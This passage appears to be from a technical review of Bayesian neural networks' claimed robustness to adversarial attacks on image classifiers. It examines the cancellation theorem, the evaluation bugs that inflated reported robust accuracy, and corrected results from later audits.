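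Some of this shrinkage would occur with any collection of differing networks. If $g$ is the true mean gradient and $V$ is the total variance of the individual gradients around it, the average $\bar{g}_n$ of $n$ independent samples satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{g}_n\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{V}{n}.$$

The second term always falls as $n$ grows, and at 100 samples the random part of the gradient is a tenth as long as it is with one sample. Only the first term, the level at which the curve flattens out, is relevant to the theorem. The low level for HMC is consistent with cancellation, but images that the BNN classifies with high confidence have small loss gradients even without cancellation. Both papers also measured the gradient of the average loss, not the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

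## What the cancellation theorem leaves unprotected

The theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues concerns the posterior mean of the gradient at points in the data subspace, in directions orthogonal to that subspace. Robustness is a different property, which requires that no input within the perturbation radius change the predicted label. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* treats protection against all gradient-based attacks as a natural consequence of the vanishing gradient. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but accept the theory as correct for gradients on the data manifold with infinite data. It remains unclear how much of an actual attack the theorem covers.

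The 2020 paper says its limiting case is "never realised in practice" and that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it. Bortolussi and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only for infinitely wide networks and the true posterior, and may not extend to attacks that don't use gradients. They still expect considerable protection in practice when a network is expressive and accurate.

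### Steps of finite length

A zero slope determines only what happens very close to the starting point, but attacks on images go much further. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 moves it a Euclidean distance of $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$.

For some kernels the distance doesn't matter. If the kernel depends only on the inner product $x \cdot x'$, an orthogonal step of any length leaves the posterior mean exactly where it was. Kernels based on distance offer no such guarantee. Suppose the data lie on a line, with a positive example (target +1) at 0 and negative examples (target −1) at −2 and 2. Take the kernel $e^{-r^2/2} + e^{-r^2/18}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs. It satisfies the theorem's conditions. Without observation noise, the posterior mean at a distance $\delta$ from the positive example, perpendicular to the line, is

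$$1.136\,e^{-\delta^2/2} - 0.136\,e^{-\delta^2/18}.$$

At $\delta = 0$ the mean equals 1 and its slope is zero, as the theorem requires. But the positive term shrinks faster than the negative one, so the mean crosses zero at $\delta \approx 2.18$ and the predicted label flips. An adversarial example therefore exists in a direction where the gradient at the clean input is exactly zero.

PGD would find it easily. The slope is already −0.49 at $\delta = 0.5$, so an attack that starts from a random point in the allowed region, as PGD often does, gets a useful gradient immediately. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the same behaviour for a Gaussian process trained on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Its mean orthogonal slope was zero on the line but not away from it, where the slope depended strongly on the assumed noise level.

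### Tiny gradients and leftover variance

Max-norm FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so a slope of $10^{-9}$ moves a pixel as far as a slope of 1. Both theory papers acknowledge that a gradient that becomes very small but keeps a meaningful sign can still produce an effective attack.

Drawing more posterior samples can even help the attacker while the measured gradient shrinks. Suppose the slope for one pixel has a posterior mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradient of a single sampled network then has the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 84% for an average over 100 networks and 99.9% for an average over 1,000. As the number of networks grows from 1 to 1,000, the typical size of the estimated gradient falls from about 0.08 to 0.01. Both papers' main evidence for image data is a plot of gradient size against the number of samples, and in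 this example such a plot would look like cancellation.

Even where the mean slope is exactly zero, the orthogonal slopes keep their full prior variance, so the average over a finite set of sampled networks still has some slope. Consider a linear score with independent $N(0,1)$ weights on 65 pixels that are black in every training image. If a defender always predicts with the same ten sampled networks, the average weight on each of these pixels has a typical size of 0.25. An attacker can only brighten black pixels, so only those with negative average weights, about half, can be used to lower the score. Brightening that half by 0.3 lowers the average score by about 2.5, or by 0.8 if the defender uses 100 networks. If the defender draws new networks for every prediction, the expected shift is zero because the attacker chose the pixels without knowing the new weights.

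### Approximate posteriors

Infinite width is probably the least important of the theorem's conditions. If a fully connected network has a symmetric prior on its first layer, then by the reflection argument its slope orthogonal to the data averages to zero over the exact posterior at any width. The requirement that the posterior be exact is harder to drop.

Mean-field VI can lose the prior's variance in directions that the training data don't constrain. Take a linear regression with two inputs, where $x_2 = 2x_1$ in all the training data, the squares of $x_1$ sum to 100, and the noise and prior variances are 1. The exact posterior still has variance 1 in the direction orthogonal to the data, $(2, -1)/\sqrt{5}$. Mean-field VI must treat the two weights as independent, and its best fit gives them variances of 1/101 and 1/401, which leaves a variance of only 0.008 in that direction. In *Dangers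 of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues make the general point that independent Gaussians can keep the prior's spread for a pixel that is always black, but not for a direction that combines many pixels.

A VI network may therefore have small orthogonal slopes because each sampled network has them, as with weight decay, rather than because large opposite slopes cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues interpret their VI results as a weaker form of the protection they found with HMC. If the calculation above carries over to their networks, much of the protection they measured with VI had a different cause.

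### How many directions real images leave free

The proof requires the data to lie in a linear subspace. On curved manifolds, Bortolussi and colleagues rely on local kernels to make cancellation hold approximately. A circle of radius $R$ roughly shows how good the approximation is. A training point at distance $r$ from $x$ lies $r^2/2R$ from the tangent line at $x$. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale $\ell$, a training point one length scale from $x$ contributes a slope orthogonal to the circle that is about $\ell/2R$ times its slope along the circle. This ratio is 5% if the radius is ten length scales, and more than half if the radius is one length scale.

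So the argument is reasonable for a gently curved manifold and a local kernel. But the kernels of wide networks aren't local in this sense. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the kernel is proportional to

$$\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. A training image at a right angle to $x$ still has $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the kernel value of an identical image. The coefficients of distant training points might happen to offset one another, but the kernel does not ensure it.

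Exactly orthogonal directions are scarce in image data. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 MNIST pixels that are zero in all 70,000 training and test images. The usual figure for the training images alone is 67, so they span at most about 717 of the 784 dimensions. Other exact linear dependencies may add a few more orthogonal directions. FashionMNIST has significantly fewer pixels that never or rarely change, according to *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with only 3,072 input values each, so there are enough photographs to span the whole input space.

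On MNIST, the exact result covers little more than some black pixels near the border, which make up about 8% of the input pixels. Deleting those pixels would give a deterministic network the same protection.

Because the span is nearly full, the two halves of the robustness argument also rely on different definitions of the manifold. The first half assumes that the loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so an attacker gains little by following a gradient along it. This is plausible if the manifold is the thin, curved set of images that look like digits. The cancellation proof, however, requires a linear subspace that contains all the training images. Nearly every point in that subspace looks like static, and nobody has trained the network to have low loss there. An attacker can therefore leave the set of digits while staying inside the span, where neither half applies. Bortolussi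 and colleagues point out that any remaining gradient along the manifold leads only to places within it where the loss is higher. If the manifold is the whole span, those places include slightly noisy digits that a person could easily read.

One might hope that directions in which the images hardly vary behave almost like orthogonal ones. Most MNIST directions are of this kind, but small variance is very different from none when there are many training images. Take 60,000 images and a direction along which they have a standard deviation of 0.01, and suppose that the position along it has a correlation of 0.01 with a label of ±1. In a linear regression with unit noise and an $N(0,1)$ prior, the weight for this direction has posterior mean

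$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01}{1 + 60{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

and standard deviation 0.38. With no variance at all, the posterior mean would be zero and the standard deviation 1. A tiny amount of variation and a barely detectable correlation thus produce an average slope nearly as large as the prior's standard deviation. An attacker can move 0.3 along this direction, thirty times the natural standard deviation.

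### Weak features that the samples agree on

The effect is much stronger when many inputs each carry a little information about the label. Suppose that a linear classifier has 784 weights, and that the posterior for each has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01. Lowering every pixel by 0.1 changes the average logit (the score before its conversion into a probability) by

$$-0.1 \times 784 \times 0.05 = -3.92.$$

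The attack lowers an image's logit from 3 to −0.92, which reduces the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.28. Averaging over sampled networks does not prevent this, because a weight would have to be five standard deviations below its mean to have the opposite sign. If the weights are independent, the shift in the logit varies between samples with a standard deviation of only $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} \times 0.01 = 0.028$. The sampled networks all misclassify the image, and their predictions barely differ.

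The theorem describes the second case, where each weight has a posterior with mean 0 and, in this example, standard deviation 0.05. An attacker who targets one sampled network can still shift its logit by about 3.1, but the best perturbation is different for every network, and the logit averaged over the posterior doesn't move. The data determine which case applies to a given direction. More data push towards the first, because the posterior standard deviation shrinks while the mean settles on a fixed value. For inputs like these, the large-data limit in the 2020 paper removes the disagreement between sampled networks that cancellation depends on.

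Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples thus applies to the posterior mean as it does to any other set of weights.

### Two details of the proof

Bortolussi and colleagues state their theorem for inner-product kernels and for kernels of the form $g\big(\sum_i (x_i - x_i')^l\big)$ with any exponent $l > 1$. They prove the inner-product case and write that the distance case follows similarly. The derivative in a direction $v$ is

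$$l\,g'(\cdot)\sum_i v_i (x_i - x_i')^{l-1}.$$

For $l = 2$, the sum is the inner product of $v$ with $x - x'$, which is zero. For other exponents, the sum is usually nonzero. For example, if the subspace is the line through $(1, 2)$, the orthogonal direction is $v = (2, -1)$, and for $l = 4$ and $x - x' = (1, 2)$ the sum is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 8 = -6$.

The mistake does little harm, because only $l = 2$ gives useful cases. For a random function $z$ with such a kernel, the variance of $z(x) - z(x')$ is twice the drop in the kernel from its value at distance zero. If $l > 2$ and $g$ is smooth, this variance shrinks faster than the squared distance, so the derivative of $z$ has zero variance and $z$ is constant. There are stronger results for three or more dimensions. *Schoenberg's Problem on Positive Definite Functions* rules out all kernels of the form $\exp(-\|x - x'\|_q^\beta)$ with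 $q > 2$, and *Second derivative test for isometric embeddings in $L_p$* credits Zastavnyi with ruling out every non-trivial kernel that is a function of such a norm. For exponents between 1 and 2, with absolute values inside the sum, valid kernels exist, but their random functions have no derivative, so the theorem does not apply to them. The result for fully connected BNNs is unaffected, since their kernels depend on inner products.

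The extension to convolutional networks is a more serious problem. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image. Bortolussi and colleagues assert in a footnote that their result also holds for such networks, where the kernel may weight the products of pixel values differently. With one convolutional layer, infinitely many filters and no pooling, the kernel is a sum over positions $p$,

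$$K(x, x') = \sum_p g(x_p \cdot x_p,\; x_p \cdot x'_p,\; x'_p \cdot x'_p),$$

where $x_p$ is the patch at position $p$. The slope now contains the products $v_p \cdot x_p$ and $v_p \cdot x'_p$ for each patch separately. That $v$ is orthogonal to every whole image makes the products sum to zero over the image (if the patches don't overlap), but it doesn't make each of them zero, and a nonlinear $g$ gives them unequal weights.

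Overlapping patches break the result even when $g$ is linear. The kernel is then $\sum_j c_j x_j x'_j$, where $c_j$ is the number of patches that contain pixel $j$. With 3×3 filters and no padding, a corner pixel is in one patch and a pixel well inside the image is in nine. Suppose a corner pixel and an inner pixel share a value $t$ in each training image, though $t$ may differ between images. The direction that raises the corner pixel and lowers the inner one by the same amount is orthogonal to all the training images, but moving along it changes the kernel with a training image at a rate proportional to $(1 - 9)t = -8t$. The prior allows steeper slopes on the inner pixel, so the posterior attributes more of the label to that pixel, and the average slope in this direction isn't zero.

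Cancellation still holds if each patch of $v$ is orthogonal to all the training patches the kernel compares it with. Izmailov and colleagues use a similar condition for convolutional layers, which requires all the patches to lie in a common flat subspace. MNIST yields about 47 million 5×5 patches, each with only 25 pixel values, so the pixel values are unlikely to satisfy the same exact linear relation in every patch.

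### When the unused directions change

The cancellation in the theorem comes from weights that the data leave undetermined. Izmailov and colleagues show that these same weights can considerably worsen predictions under covariate shift, when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, for instance because of camera noise.

A single ReLU unit shows how zero average slope and damage can go together. Let the unit receive a total input of $a$ from a normal image, and let a disturbance of length $\delta$ in an unused direction add $\delta w$, with $w$ still distributed as $N(0,1)$. The average output over the posterior is

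$$a\,\Phi(a/\delta) + \delta\,\varphi(a/\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. For $a = -1$ the unit is off and its output is 0. At $\delta = 0.3$ the average output is still practically 0, but it is 0.40 at $\delta = 2$ and 1.53 at $\delta = 5$. Positive and negative weights don't cancel here, because a ReLU passes on only positive totals. Izmailov and colleagues prove an extreme version of this: under some technical conditions, a large enough disturbance of one formerly black pixel makes a sampled network's label independent of the rest of the image.

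Their experiments compared HMC with single networks trained with weight decay, on ordinary test images and corrupted copies. The table gives results for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| Corruption of MNIST test images | Single network | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
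| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edge detection | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

*Accuracy under corruption, from Izmailov and colleagues.*

HMC is the closest of the three to the exact posterior, and it did worst on every corruption except the stripe, where it was about level with the single network. Mean-field VI did far better than HMC under noise and brightness changes, as one would expect if mean-field VI loses most of the prior's spread. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer BNN sampled with HMC was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network on clean images. On the most heavily pixelated images, the BNN was 44% accurate and the single network was 69% accurate.

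These corruptions are much larger than typical adversarial perturbations, as Izmailov and colleagues note. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 3, compared with about 1 for the training pixels. The results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the slope at the data.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that removes most of the unused variation. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution

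$$w \sim N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs (or patches, for a convolutional layer), $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is here a small constant, not the perturbation radius. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$, so it is almost zero where the inputs don't vary. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%.

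The EmpCov prior did not help much with brightness or fog, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant to every pixel changes a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, substantially improved accuracy on both corruptions. Neither prior solved the problem completely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the BNN with the EmpCov prior still did worse than a single network.

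The EmpCov prior would make orthogonal slopes small in every sampled network, so adversarial robustness would depend much less on cancellation. It would not help in the example with 784 weak features, because there the data determine the weights and the prior has little influence.

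## Reported robust accuracy and the evaluation errors behind it

Several groups have measured how accurate trained BNNs are under attack, which the theorem doesn't predict. Their figures range from near-complete robustness to a slight advantage over ordinary networks. Feng and colleagues later read the public code behind some of these results and found errors that had weakened the attacks.

### The 2020 figures

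*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* reports attacks on BNNs trained with HMC and VI, using 500 test images and a radius of 0.1. The researchers averaged each gradient over 250 posterior samples and ran PGD for 15 steps. As a control, they tried a random attack that moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 with equal probability.

| Network | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
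| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

*Accuracy after each attack at radius 0.1, from the 2020 paper.*

Random perturbations lowered the accuracy of three of the four networks more than PGD did. On FashionMNIST, the VI network misclassified 86 more of the 500 images under random perturbations than under PGD. In the 2020 paper, this is taken as confirmation that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective, which is fair but incomplete. Robust accuracy has to count every perturbation within the radius, including the random ones, so it was at most 85.0% for the HMC network on MNIST and at most 74.4% for the VI network on FashionMNIST. PGD was also less effective than the single-step FGSM against three of the four networks, which is another common symptom of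 gradient masking.

At the request of the paper's reviewers, the researchers tested ordinary baselines on 1,000 MNIST images. Under PGD attack, a deterministic network had 1.45% accuracy, an ensemble of 100 such networks had 0.3%, and a VI network had 89.8%. Their clean accuracies were all between 96% and 99.4%. The researchers concluded that averaging over networks is not enough for robustness and that the posterior must also contribute. The 88-point gap between the VI and deterministic networks is surprising, though, because mean-field VI can lose most of the variance that cancellation depends on. If cancellation were the cause, VI should benefit much less than HMC.

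### The 2024 figures

The 2024 journal version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues has new and less extreme figures. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the attacker averaged gradients over 50 posterior samples. The radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. The researchers used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), a slower search for a small perturbation that changes the label.

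| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, SGD | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

*Clean accuracy and the share of images on which each attack failed, from Bortolussi and colleagues.*

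PGD is now a stronger attack than FGSM in every row, so the oddest feature of the 2020 results is gone. HMC still has a large advantage on MNIST, 53 points over SGD. However, the HMC network is 7 points less accurate on clean images, and its 91.4% is about what a plain linear classifier achieves. A network that fits the data so loosely may have a smoother output, which would make it harder to fool at a small radius for reasons unrelated to posterior averaging. The attacks also still follow the gradient of the average loss, which weakens them only against BNNs, so some unknown part of the gap comes from the attack.

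Both papers also include a study of more than 1,000 BNNs that varied in width, depth, activation function and training settings. The researchers attacked each network with FGSM and measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed. Among HMC networks on MNIST, the predictions of more accurate networks changed less. Deterministic networks showed the familiar trade-off, with more accurate networks being less robust, and VI networks showed a milder form of it. Wider BNNs also tended to be more robust. Bortolussi and colleagues interpret the HMC pattern as suggesting that accurate, wide networks come close to the conditions of the theorem.

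Gradient masking could produce the same pattern. If the computed gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, the probabilities stay the same, and the image would be scored as perfectly robust. Accurate networks tend to be confident, and confident networks have small gradients. The researchers also chose a different radius for each training method according to its average robustness, so the results show trends within a method but can't be used to rank the methods.

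Blaas and Roberts (2021), as summarised by Feng and colleagues, varied the prior of a three-layer VI network and found the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Narrow priors limited how fast the output could change with the input, which made the network more robust but left it unable to fit the data. Wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust.

### Other positive reports

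Three further papers from 2021 reported some robustness. In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues trained a BNN with a penalty on the expected spectral norms of its weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms across the layers limits how far a perturbation can move the output, so the penalty should make the network less sensitive. They reported higher accuracy under attack on MNIST and CIFAR, mostly at smaller radii than the customary ones.

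Uchendu and colleagues trained two standard convolutional architectures, VGG and DenseNet, with VI and found them marginally more robust than deterministic versions. Pang and colleagues reported surprising robustness for Bayesian VGG networks. Neither group released code, so Feng and colleagues could not check how either group had computed its attacks.

### Saturated logits

The code for the 2020 paper computes the gradient of the average loss, which on its own would weaken the attack but not disable it. The more serious problem Feng and colleagues found was that the networks' logits were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero.

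With two classes and a gap of $g$ between their logits, the favoured class has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$ is $p(1 - p)$. At a gap of 5 this derivative is 0.0066, which is small but usable. At a gap of 20 it should be about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but the 32-bit arithmetic normally used for neural networks rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and the derivative to exactly 0. A gradient-based attack that starts there cannot tell which way to change the input, even if an adversarial example is very close.

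The code itself suggests why the logits were so large. In the VI code that Feng and colleagues reproduce, the mean of each weight starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution, whatever the width of the layer. An MNIST image has a typical Euclidean length of about 9.4. In a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, such weights produce logits with a typical size of

$$\frac{9.4}{\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{512} \approx 150,$$

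and each further layer multiplies this again. Training changes the weights, but the researchers also used a standard normal prior, under which weights of this size are entirely typical.

Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, so a gap of 500 between logits became 5. They then counted a resulting image as adversarial only if the original BNN mislabeled it, so the rescaling can't create false successes.

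### Softmax applied twice

A softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Deterministic networks usually output logits, and standard attack software applies the softmax as part of the loss. A BNN has to apply it earlier, because it averages probabilities. If a researcher passes those probabilities to standard software, it treats them as logits and applies a second softmax. Feng and colleagues found this error in all the code they examined.

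The second softmax makes the probabilities far more even. A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.01}} \approx 0.73$$

for the first class and 0.27 for the second. With ten classes, complete certainty becomes $e/(e + 9) \approx 0.23$. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct cross-entropy runs from zero to infinity.

Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack. But the flattening alone should do little to weaken max-norm FGSM and PGD, because they use only the sign of each gradient component. With two classes, the doubled loss is $\log(1 + e^{1-2p})$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. It falls as $p$ rises, just as $-\log p$ does, so every component of the gradient keeps its sign. With ten classes, the gradient's direction is also unchanged when the BNN is nearly certain of the right answer, as it is at the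 start of most attacks.

The second softmax can partly offset the average-loss error. In the earlier example, where the true class has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, it changes the derivative of the average loss from −1.19 to −0.005 if there are two classes. The derivative still has the wrong sign, but the sample that was already fooled no longer dominates it.

Saturation is therefore the most likely main cause of the high robust accuracy reported in 2020. This is an inference, because Feng and colleagues corrected the errors together and give no separate figure for each.

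### One sampled network and an enormous step

The code of Zhang and colleagues had two further problems. At each step, the attack took its gradient from a single randomly drawn network. The PGD step size, which is normally smaller than the perturbation radius, was 10,000 according to Feng and colleagues' text and 100,000 in the code they reproduce.

After each step, the code clips the perturbation to the allowed range. With a step this large, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves to one end of its range, wherever it was before. The final perturbation depends almost entirely on the sign of the last gradient. The 15 steps therefore amount to little more than one FGSM step against one sampled network, taken from an arbitrary starting point. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the radius and averaged the predictions of 20 networks.

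### The corrected figures

On MNIST, almost nothing remained of the accuracy reported in 2020.

| Network and attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| VI, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

*Accuracy on MNIST under attack, from Feng and colleagues. The reported figures are for a radius of 0.1 and the corrected ones for 0.3.*

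These columns don't isolate the effect of the errors, because the second uses a radius three times as large and the corrected PGD took 40 steps instead of 15. Radius makes a large difference in this range. In the 2024 results, an ordinary SGD network still had 33.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, while standard networks fail almost completely at 0.3. The corrected figures show that these BNNs have no meaningful robustness at 0.3, the customary MNIST radius, but not how accurate they would be under a correct attack at 0.1, where the original claim was made.

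The audit tested Zhang and colleagues' network at the same radii before and after correcting the code. At 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, accuracy under PGD was 11.4% with the original code and 4.2% with the corrected code. At 0.3, it fell from 3.6% to 0.04%. The network misclassified most inputs even under the faulty attack, so here the errors distorted a comparison between weak networks rather than making a vulnerable network look safe. Feng and colleagues found no significant gain from the regulariser at either radius.

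Feng and colleagues also found the averaged loss gradients and the doubled softmax in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021), who modified BNN training to obtain certified robustness. With those errors, the measured robust accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST was 40% at radius 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

### Whether the audit covers the 2024 figures

Feng and colleagues attribute the 97.0% and 93.8% to both the 2020 paper and the 2024 journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues, but the journal version does not contain those numbers. It uses different networks and links to a different code repository from the one audited. The audit therefore does not cover the journal version's figures of 86.4% for HMC and 50.8% for VI, and the programming errors it found may not affect them.

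However, the weaker objective carries over, because Bortolussi and colleagues define the attack with it. The journal accepted their paper on 30 March 2024, and the paper does not cite the audit.

*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) still cites both papers, which Wicker co-authored. It applies Bayesian methods to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and tests their stability by adding random noise to the input. At the highest noise level, the overlap between the subnetworks chosen with and without noise was 0.53 for an ordinary model and 0.61 for the Bayesian versions. Because the noise was random, this is not evidence about attacks, and Li and Wicker caution that their methods do not by themselves prevent adversarial manipulation of prompts.

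### Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

A direct test for gradient masking is to attack the same network at the same radius with and without its gradients. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) did this in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* for BNNs trained with five inference methods, including HMC and VI. They used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, and their gradient-based attack was PGD with five steps.

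Their most successful method on HMC networks was a genetic algorithm. It starts with random perturbations inside the allowed region and scores each by the loss it causes. It then repeatedly draws pairs, keeps the better of each, combines the winners and randomly changes some of the results. A second method trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions, attacks the imitation with gradients, and uses the resulting images on the BNN. The third, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the gradient from small changes in the loss.

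The HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. Attacks through the imitation network did considerably better than PGD, while ZOO did about as well as PGD. On FashionMNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC, but PGD was the best attack on networks trained with the other four methods.

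The HMC networks had many adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and two of the 2020 paper's authors found them. Yuan and colleagues point out that the remaining accuracy was still well above that of deterministic networks. But a genetic algorithm has to search 784 dimensions by trial and error, and five steps is very few for PGD, so the remaining accuracy is an upper limit on the networks' robustness, which could be far lower.

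Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO alone. They chose it because it had worked against networks that hide their gradients, and they found it much less effective on BNNs than on deterministic networks. As in their study of 1,000 networks, the radius differed between training methods. The attack itself is also less independent of PGD than it appears. For each pixel $j$, ZOO computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_j) - L(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

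where $e_j$ changes only that pixel and $h$ is small. This helps when software can't differentiate some part of the network. It doesn't help when the loss is flat to machine precision. If the logit gap is 200 and the change of one pixel moves it to 199.9 or 200.1, the probability rounds to 1 both times and the estimated gradient is zero. Finite differences can thus fail from saturation in the same way as exact gradients. They also don't correct the objective: Yuan and colleagues describe their version as an estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, which is the average loss again.

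The genetic algorithm can escape a flat region because its perturbations are as large as the radius allows. Saturation would therefore explain why it beat PGD while ZOO did not, but cancellation would explain this equally well, because a zero slope at the clean image doesn't stop the prediction from changing further away. Saturation is also less likely in these networks than in the 2020 networks, because Yuan and colleagues used priors that shrink the weights as layers get wider. The experiment doesn't show why PGD failed, but under either explanation, the accuracy measured under PGD was not robust accuracy.

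### Checks that would have caught the errors

Feng and colleagues end their audit with seven recommendations for evaluating BNNs. They advise researchers to attack the loss of the average prediction, remove the extra softmax, and keep normalisation layers fixed during the test while leaving random components such as dropout switched on. If PGD fails, researchers should try AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. They should also design attacks for the whole system, including its uncertainty estimate if it relies on one.

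Another recommendation is to increase the radius until the network fails. On MNIST, a radius of 0.5 is enough, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do much better than guessing. If an attack still leaves 90% accuracy at that radius, the attack is flawed. When a BNN seems to withstand an attack, Feng and colleagues suggest removing the randomness by attacking a deterministic network with weights taken from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.

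They also advise monitoring the gradients, which should never vanish during an attack on accuracy. A BNN's average gradient can be tiny because the sampled networks' gradients cancel out, even though they are not small individually, or because most of the sampled networks are saturated and have a gradient of exactly zero. Checking the gradients of individual samples can distinguish the two cases.

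The 2020 paper reports that single networks had gradients far from zero, which seems to favour cancellation, but huge logits could produce the same result. A network with huge logits can have a zero gradient on nearly every image and a very large one on the few it gets wrong. Averaging over more sampled networks dilutes those few large values, so the average gradient would shrink towards zero in this case too. Counting how often each sampled network's gradient is exactly zero would show which explanation is right.

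## Direct attacks on Bayesian networks with correct gradients

In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) counted how often the gradients of individual sampled networks vanish. On MNIST, between 60.6% and 86.6% of the gradients of HMC and VI networks vanished before any averaging, so cancellation between samples does not explain most of the vanishing gradients. With VI on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), vanishing gradients were not a problem. BNNs can therefore have usable gradients, and a correct attack on newly trained BNNs tests their robustness more directly than repairing old code does.

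### Accuracy at the customary radii

Feng and colleagues trained BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field VI and FSVI, along with deterministic networks of the same architectures. The architectures were a small four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier whose roughly 11 million weights make it too large for HMC on ordinary hardware. The attack used 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the average prediction, with ten posterior samples per step. The BNN then classified each altered image by averaging the predictions of 100 posterior samples.

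| CNN | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 5.37% |
| Mean-field VI | 99.21% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 5.50% |
| FSVI | 99.27% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 5.45% |
| Deterministic | 99.34% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 8.02% |

*Accuracy at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for FashionMNIST, from Feng and colleagues.*

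Under PGD, every network's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. The deterministic network was slightly more accurate than any of the BNNs on both datasets, though the differences are too small to matter. Feng and colleagues did not tune the attack to eliminate the last few per cent of accuracy, and they believe a better attack could bring it close to zero.

On CIFAR-10, they tested only ResNet-18.

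| ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field VI | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| FSVI | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Deterministic | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, from Feng and colleagues.*

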